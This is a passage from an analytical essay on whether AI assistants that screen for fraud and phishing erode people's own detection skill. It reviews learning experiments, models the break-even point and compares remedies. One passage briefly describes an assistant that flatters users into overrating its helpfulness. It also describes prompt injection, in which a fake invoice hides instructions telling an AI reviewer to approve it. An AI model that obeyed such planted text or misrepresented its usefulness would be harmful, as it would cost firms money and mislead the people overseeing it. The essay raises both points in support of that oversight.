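Several trials of AI help with learning followed a comparison group that worked without AI over the same period, which neither the Polish study of endoscopists nor the month-long study of fake news did. None of the trials concerns manipulation, but they can show whether people who get help from an AI end up less able than people who practise without it, and they offer some evidence about why.

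### Mathematics lessons in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

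The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct answer to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

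| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The AI rows add the estimated effects to the control group's averages. Relative to the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores, with an interval from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2.

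No group skipped practice altogether, so the trial can't show whether students lost skill they already had or learned less than they otherwise would have. The second is more likely, because they were still learning the material.

Copying seems to be the main reason. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer, yet it was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it the same question repeatedly. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

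The AI's errors may still have done some harm. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect of faulty reasoning on the exam. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated harm was only 3.5 marks and could be due to chance. This makes it harder to credit the hints for GPT Tutor's results, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and avoided most of GPT Base's mistakes.

In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, ChatGPT's help with mathematics produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. Because this comparison is with no help, the hints may still be no better than a textbook.

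The students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam performance.

### Giving up after a quarter of an hour

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments that recruited 1,222 people in total. Each took about 15 minutes. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

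The table shows how they did on those last three problems. Cohen's d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations (it is not the d' of signal detection theory).

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Cohen's d | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
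| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment is the least reliable because it excluded people partly for poor practice scores, and the control group lost 43 people while the AI group lost only 6. When Liu and colleagues used the pretest instead, the gap in fractions fell from 17 points to 6.

The evidence that people gave up more is also weaker in the repeated experiment, where the difference in skipping could be due to chance. Skipping also doesn't explain the whole gap, because people in the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the control group. They may have put less effort into those problems too, or missed practice that the control group got. The design can't separate these explanations, because the AI took away the practice and made answers effortless at the same time.

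Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The AI group may also have been irritated, because it lost a tool that would answer every question, while the control group lost a sidebar of solutions it had already seen.

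Paying people for correct answers may make them less likely to give up. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 124 people for solving logic puzzles correctly. In the middle phase, some could spend points to have an AI reveal the position of one object, at either a low or a high price. Afterwards, without the AI, all the groups were about equally accurate, but those offered the low price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had the AI. They apparently kept trying but worked more slowly, which fits missed practice better than reduced persistence.

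Skill grew more among people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. How many times they asked made no clear difference once Wu and colleagues accounted for this. But they randomised only the price of help, and people who work longer before asking may learn faster anyway.

The same problem affects a hopeful result about hints. In the repeated fractions experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. However, the 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had help. Those 37 were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though the short pretest had found no significant difference. The people who chose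 hints may also have differed from those who asked for answers.

### Programmers who met fewer errors

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74), with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

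The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think much of the control group's learning came from resolving errors on their own. They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns of use.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
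|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

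People who asked only about concepts met many errors and fixed them alone. The last pattern is almost the same as the first except for the follow-up questions, yet the scores are far apart. One group had two people and the other had four, so the effect of follow-up questions is only a suggestion worth testing. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra work doesn't seem to help unless it involves thinking about the code.

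People taking an unaided test online may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use other help, so some of their control group may have used AI throughout, including on the final problems. That would make the AI group look worse than it should.

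The trials in Turkey, the trials of fractions and reading, and the trials of programming all tested people in the same session as the help. A study of chess training suggests that a deficit can last longer. Some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system regulated help for others. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, the gap between the two groups remained weeks after training ended. The study compared two ways of giving AI help, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without any.

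Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for a lasting effect on college students using an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require handling a graph on the screen. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%) over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The study wasn't randomised, and the researchers couldn't see who had used AI, but the odds rose sharply in unsupervised tests, as they would if students were getting answers from a chatbot.

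### Help that left no deficit

AI help doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a 16-minute game in which they clicked to intercept moving objects worth different numbers of points. An AI suggested where to click next in both halves of the game, in one half, or in neither. Players who had the AI throughout scored about 10 percentage points higher than those who never had it.

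People who had the AI only in the first half performed worse when it was switched off, but they then did about as well as people who had played without it from the start. Karny and colleagues therefore detected neither a loss of skill nor any extra learning. With 48 people in each of these groups and no equivalence test, they could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

The AI marked a spot, but the players still had to get there in time, and they caught only 70% to 80% of the objects it suggested. Karny and colleagues think the game depended on quick perceptual decisions that players couldn't easily hand over, and they expect people to rely more on AI in tasks that need strategy. GPT Base, by contrast, could do an entire mathematics problem.

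Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. They did no better than people who only saw an AI-written letter they couldn't edit, so the benefit may have come from seeing a good example. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after people stopped using the AI, and some gains remained. However, its follow-up questions were about the task people had just finished, so they didn't test the same skill on a new task.

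### What should carry over to detecting manipulation

Copying should carry over easily to AI warnings about manipulation. Students in Bastani's trial copied answers even though they had an exam coming. A clerk has no exam to prepare for and wants to get the invoices paid, so a red warning banner is reason enough to stop reading.

How much copying harms a clerk's skill depends on what the clerk would otherwise have learned. The risk to clerks is probably lower than the school and programming trials suggest, because the control groups in those trials worked through one problem after another and had textbooks or error messages to learn from. Clerks get much poorer feedback from ordinary mail, so losing that practice shouldn't reduce their skill much. A trainee security analyst whose senior colleague corrects their mistakes is much closer to the students and could miss as much learning as they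 did.

Learning from errors is harder to arrange for a clerk than for a programmer. A programmer's error wastes a few minutes, but a clerk's can lose the firm a large payment, so an assistant should prevent it if possible. Harmless practice messages could let the clerk make mistakes safely. But in the company that Lain and colleagues studied, people assigned to see a training page after falling for a practice message went on to fall for more of them, so the practice would need testing too.

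Reduced persistence can only affect a check that someone has thought of making. A fraction on the screen is obviously a problem to solve, but a fake invoice looks like ordinary work, so a clerk may not think to check it. A clerk who does become suspicious has to find the supplier's number on an old invoice, call and perhaps wait, and someone used to a verdict within seconds might not bother. The logic puzzles suggest that people keep going when mistakes have consequences for them, so the effect may be weaker at work than among crowdworkers paid a flat fee. Researchers could test persistence by taking the assistant away, giving people a doubtful invoice and a phone line with a five-minute queue, and counting how many stay on the line.

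Hints suit a classroom because a wrong practice answer does no harm. If a clerk is about to pay a fraudster, an assistant that only asks what looks odd about the bank details is withholding a warning. The guiding questions in the fake-news dialogues have the same limitation. The assistant could block the payment first and ask the question afterwards, or keep its hints for practice messages. Letting users choose between a hint and an answer probably wouldn't be enough. In the chess study, students who could get help on demand requested it about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12, INSEAD Knowledge reports, although they understood that overusing it would hurt their learning. A clerk with a full inbox has even less reason to limit their requests.

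A busy user may still learn something without trying. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this incidental learning with 221 people and repeated the experiment with 270. People who saw an AI's explanation without a recommendation, and so had to reach their own decision, learned more than people who got only minimal feedback on their decisions. A warning might teach in the same way if it showed a clerk that the bank details had changed since the last invoice and let the clerk decide what that meant. But the participants were there to make those decisions, and a busy clerk may click past a warning that doesn't give a verdict.

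## When a loss of detection skill would matter

If a long-term study found that protective assistants erode people's ability to spot manipulation, some people would call that a serious harm, and others would consider it no worse than forgetting long division. The disagreement is largely about how many attacks never pass through the assistant, and who notices when the assistant itself goes wrong.

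### The case for letting the skill go

People often hand mental work to tools, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* gives shopping lists and calculators as everyday examples. Few people do a firm's accounts by hand to stay in practice. If a filter catches fake invoices better than a clerk does, the clerk can spend the time on something else.

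Some security experts say that users should never have needed the skill. In Schneier on Security's *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath (2025) tell the industry to stop trying to fix the user. Nobody expects diners to inspect the kitchen or passengers to read the plane's maintenance log, because laws make restaurants and planes safe for people who can't judge them. Expertise doesn't make anyone immune either, as the security researcher Troy Hunt and the activist Cory Doctorow both fell for phishing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that relying on staff to spot phishing can waste time and money. A post on its blog says that "being able to spot a phish is not their job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses*).

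*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) estimates how much time users waste on security precautions. If an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user a year, or about a second a day. A precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day reading web addresses, their time would be worth about 100 times all phishing losses. Advice on spotting fake addresses also goes out of date. Once people knew to distrust addresses made of numbers, phishers switched to misspelt names, and then to fake addresses that begin with the bank's real one.

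But Herley was writing about consumers, whose banks refunded nearly all the stolen money. A firm that pays a fraudster may never get the money back. If it expects to lose $50,000 this way once in ten years, preventing the loss is worth $5,000 a year. At $30 an hour, that would pay for 167 hours of checking, or five minutes for each of 2,000 invoices. The same cost-benefit calculation can therefore justify a good deal of checking by the clerk, even though it doesn't for consumers.

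### The case for keeping it

Comparing AI protection to a calculator understates the risk of losing detection skill. Manipulators can change their tactics to get past a filter, a problem calculators don't face with arithmetic. A filter's failure is also harder to notice than a calculator's dead battery, because a filter that has stopped working looks just like one with nothing to block.

In a theoretical review, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that handing practice of a skill to AI will almost certainly weaken it. The experiments on detecting manipulation don't support that much confidence. The review also distinguishes skills from basic abilities such as attention and working memory, which they think are much harder to damage. If they are right, a clerk who has lost the skill still has the abilities needed to relearn it, and the harm comes from the manipulation the clerk misses before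 then.

Relearning is harder to arrange if the problem is the assistant itself. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could serve as an "epistemic backstop" that flags fallacies in a speech or checks a broker's advice for conflicts of interest. It also points out that attackers can hide instructions in material an AI system reads. A fake invoice, for example, could contain hidden instructions to approve it. The assistant's aims may also cause trouble without any attacker. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Iason Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) notes that an assistant built to satisfy its user may lead the user to overestimate how helpful it is.

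People may be poor at noticing when a tool they rely on is wrong or has been tampered with. In the experiments in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers inserted items into the external records people were using to remember things. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the inserted items as original. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes laboratory puzzles in which people often submitted a chatbot's wrong answers, even when correct ones earned a bonus. Outside the laboratory, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who treated an assistant as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word.

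This is the best argument for keeping some skill, but it doesn't show that the skill worth keeping is spotting phishing. A clerk who never misses a misspelt address may not notice that the assistant favours one supplier. An outside auditor, or a second assistant from another company, might be more likely to notice. Either would be like the restaurant inspector, which Schneier and Vishwanath concede the internet doesn't have. They don't expect governments to regulate the internet, so they ask for tools that help users think.

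Losing detection skill might also matter regardless of how many attacks succeed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* holds that manipulation wrongs people by disrespecting their autonomy, even apart from any harm. Someone who can no longer judge for themselves might seem to have lost some autonomy too. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) adds that people who have gradually handed over their judgement may be quite content, so their satisfaction proves little. Still, people can freely hand over a task, as they do with accountants. Whether they could take it back probably matters more, and *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cautions that having the final say doesn't by itself give a user control. For example, a clerk who approves each payment but can't assess any of them has the final say but little control.

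### Nudges and boosts

Behavioural scientists have had a similar argument about public policy. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or much changing the financial incentives. The standard example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which improve people's competence to choose for themselves. They count warnings and nutrition labels as borderline cases that help with one decision in one place.

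A banner on a suspicious email is therefore on the border between a nudge and a boost, and a course on reading web addresses is a boost. A silent filter removes the option of reading the message, so it is not strictly a nudge unless the clerk can look in a quarantine folder.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose testing an intervention by removing it and seeing what happens. It was probably a nudge if behaviour returns to where it started, and more likely a boost if the change persists. By this test, explained browser warnings look like a boost, though only over a few minutes.

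The test has no category for people who end up worse at detecting manipulation than they were at the start. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff assume that a nudge doesn't change competence, though they allow that a nudge repeated for years may build a routine that continues after the nudge is removed. If repetition can build a routine, it can presumably also weaken one.

Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, list circumstances that make nudging questionable, including choice environments designed by people who don't have the user's interests at heart and a wish for lasting behaviour that carries over to other settings. Both apply to manipulation. A fraudster can reach the clerk through channels the assistant's vendor doesn't control, but the clerk can use their own detection skill on any channel. However, Herzog and Hertwig also say that boosts work only on people with the ability and motivation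 to learn, and a clerk with a full inbox may have little motivation. They see boosts as a first line of response while slower measures catch up, not as a replacement for regulation.

### A break-even model

Whether lost skill outweighs the protection depends on three quantities. Let k be the share of attacks the assistant sees, s the share of those it stops, and m the share of the remaining attacks that the user misses. Then:

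share of attacks that succeed = m × (k(1 − s) + 1 − k) = m × (1 − ks)

The term k(1 − s) is the share of attacks the assistant sees but fails to stop, and 1 − k is the share it never sees. Suppose the clerk missed 30% of attacks before getting an assistant that stops 95% of those it sees. The clerk is worse off with the assistant only if the clerk's own miss rate rises above 30% ÷ (1 − 0.95k).

| Attacks the assistant sees (k) | Succeed if the clerk still misses 30% | Succeed if the clerk now misses 50% | Miss rate above which the clerk is worse off |
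|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.35% | 7.25% | None |
| 70% | 10.05% | 16.75% | 90% |
| 50% | 15.75% | 26.25% | 57% |
| 20% | 24.30% | 40.50% | 37% |

At 90% coverage, only 14.5% of attacks would get through even if the clerk caught none, less than half the original rate. A modest loss of skill is enough to cancel the benefit when coverage is 20%.

The colonoscopy studies suggest roughly how large a realistic loss might be. If the clerk's detection fell by the same proportion as the Polish doctors', the miss rate would rise from 30% to about 45%. The smaller fall among experienced Norwegian doctors, which may have been due to chance, would raise it to about 33%. At 20% coverage, the clerk would be worse off with the assistant after the Polish-sized loss, but not after the Norwegian-sized one.

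All of this assumes that the clerk gets worse at detecting attacks on every channel. Suppose instead that the clerk's miss rate rises to 50% for email, which the assistant monitors, but stays at 30% for phone calls, which it doesn't. At 20% coverage, 24.5% of attacks would succeed, still fewer than with no assistant. In this case the assistant would not do net harm at any level of coverage, because it stops far more email attacks than the clerk did.

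Losing detection skill is dangerous when the loss extends to settings the assistant doesn't protect, such as phone calls when it filters only email. How far the loss extends should depend on its cause. Forgetting how to read a web address won't make a clerk worse at spotting fraud on the phone, but a clerk who never learned that fraudsters invent emergencies will be weak at spotting it in both email and calls. A clerk who has grown complacent about email should be complacent about calls only if they think the assistant covers those too. No experiment appears to have tested how well people detect manipulation on calls after a long period of filtered email.

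Outages matter little in the model. If the assistant is down 1% of the time, the 7.25% in the table rises only to about 7.7%, unless attackers know when it is down. Losing the assistant through a change of job matters more. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on assistive robots, warns that people who have come to defer to a robot may suddenly be less capable when they lose it, and argues that its makers should help them regain their independence.

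Even then, the clerk may fall for fewer attacks overall. At 90% coverage, a year with the assistant prevents about 23 successful attacks for every 100 attempts (30 minus 7.25). A year without it afterwards adds 20 (50 minus 30), assuming the clerk regains no detection skill in that time. However, the old employer gets the benefit and the new one bears the loss, so neither has much reason to ask whether the benefit outweighs the loss.

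### When attackers change channels

Attackers can reduce coverage by switching to channels the assistant doesn't watch. A fraudulent email has to get past the assistant and then fool the clerk, while a phone call only has to fool the clerk. If the clerk is equally likely to fall for either, the call is 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as likely to succeed, where s is the share of attacks the filter stops. With a filter that stops 95%, the call is 20 times as likely to succeed, so the fraudster gains by switching unless a call costs more than 20 times as much as an email.

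Suppose a firm faces 100 attacks, 90 by email and 10 by phone, its assistant screens only email, and its staff now miss 50% of the attacks that reach them. About seven attacks succeed. If the fraudsters switch half of the email attacks to phone calls, the share the assistant screens falls to 45% and nearly 29 attacks succeed. Once that share drops below about 42%, the firm does worse than it did when it had no assistant and its staff had their original skill.

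A better filter wouldn't help much at that point. If the filter covers 20% of attempts, raising the share of those it stops from 95% to 99% lowers the overall success rate only from 40.5% to 40.1%. It also makes a phone call 100 times as likely to succeed as an email, which gives fraudsters who still use email more reason to switch.

The example may exaggerate, because calls take longer than emails, so fraudsters who switch to calling may have to make fewer attempts. But AI is weakening that protection. Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre reports that voice phishing is rising, with callers using realistic audio to pose as trusted contacts. AI assistants may also struggle to protect people from scams by text or phone. Schneier and Vishwanath note that a text message gives software little context, and that it is hard to warn someone during a call without disrupting it.

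### What the remedies cost

A firm can respond by restoring its staff's skill or by widening the assistant's coverage. Bringing the miss rate back from 50% to 30% stops about 16 more of every 100 attacks at 20% coverage, but only about three more at 90%. Widening coverage from 20% to 54% would stop as many attacks as fully restoring the skill at 20% coverage. The table shows how much staff time some remedies might take, using invented but plausible workloads.

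| Remedy | Example | Time per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Sort 20 harmless messages a month, at 30 seconds each | 2 hours |
| Simulated attacks | Deal with one fake a month, at a minute each | 12 minutes |
| Judgement before verdict | Spend 10 seconds on each of 10 flagged messages a day | 6 hours |
| Wider coverage | Let the assistant screen texts and calls | Little, apart from false alarms |
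| Call-back rule | Phone the supplier about 40 changes of bank details, at 5 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Any of these would fit easily within the clerk's 167 hours, but each of the first three would take more than the six minutes a year that Herley's example allows a consumer.

Unaided practice is the remedy with the strongest evidence from fields other than email. In the cockpit simulations, ten minutes of manual control made people more watchful afterwards. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI and their detection rate still fell, so practice may not be enough if people do it inattentively. Nobody seems to have tested unaided practice with an email filter.

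Simulated attacks are cheap to send, and firms have tested them far more than the other remedies, with disappointing results. The training attached to them prevented perhaps one click in six at the American hospital and may have backfired at the company Lain and colleagues studied. The simulations are more useful for measuring detection skill. *Responsible Personalisation* points out that habits that erode independence tend to count as success in a system's usage statistics, and Marchal and colleagues warn that deskilling may take years to appear. A firm that sends a few fakes of known difficulty every year, mixed with some unfamiliar but honest messages, would at least have an estimate of m. It should do this without shaming anyone, because people who fear blame report late or not at all. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC still considers training worthwhile, both because staff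 who report suspicious messages improve the firm's intelligence and because attackers reach firms through employees' personal accounts, which the firm's filter doesn't cover.

Asking users for their own judgement before showing the assistant's verdict can reduce over-reliance while the assistant is on, according to research reviewed in *When History Overrides Intent*. Evidence that it helps them later is weak, since the health-claim study found no detectable advantage after a delay. Asking first is also the most tedious remedy in the table. Marchal and colleagues want assistants to support reasoning instead of replacing it, but acknowledge that users may find such help pedantic. Asking the clerk about one flagged message in ten would cut the time required to about 37 minutes a year, and the assistant could hold the message until the clerk had answered.

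The main attraction of wider coverage is that it works without any effort from users. Some of it needs no AI. For example, the NCSC recommends DMARC, an email standard that stops outsiders from sending mail that appears to come from a firm's own domain. But an assistant that screens calls has to listen to them, and many people would object to that. False alarms are the other drawback. Smith and colleagues say poorly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical of AI-mediated information in general, and Schneier and Vishwanath expect people who get such warnings to learn to ignore their own suspicions.

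The call-back rule may give a clerk the most protection for the effort. Whenever anyone asks, through any channel, to change a supplier's bank details, the clerk phones the supplier on a number from an old invoice. The clerk doesn't have to recognise a fake, so the rule works against a stolen account or a cloned voice as well as a misspelt address. Similarly, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that teaching small-business owners rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, improved their finances more than standard accounting lessons did. They also report that people taught a simple method for working out probabilities could use it just as well 15 weeks later. But a rule like call-back protects only against the fraud it was written for, so it doesn't help someone whose chatbot is steering them towards a bad loan.

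Some people need the full skill however much the filter covers, because someone has to find what it misses and correct the filter. In a firm with 1,000 employees, two hours of practice per person each year would take 2,000 hours, more than one full-time analyst works. If the firm's assistant already screens most attacks, the firm would probably do better to hire the analyst and have them regularly sort unfiltered mail by hand.
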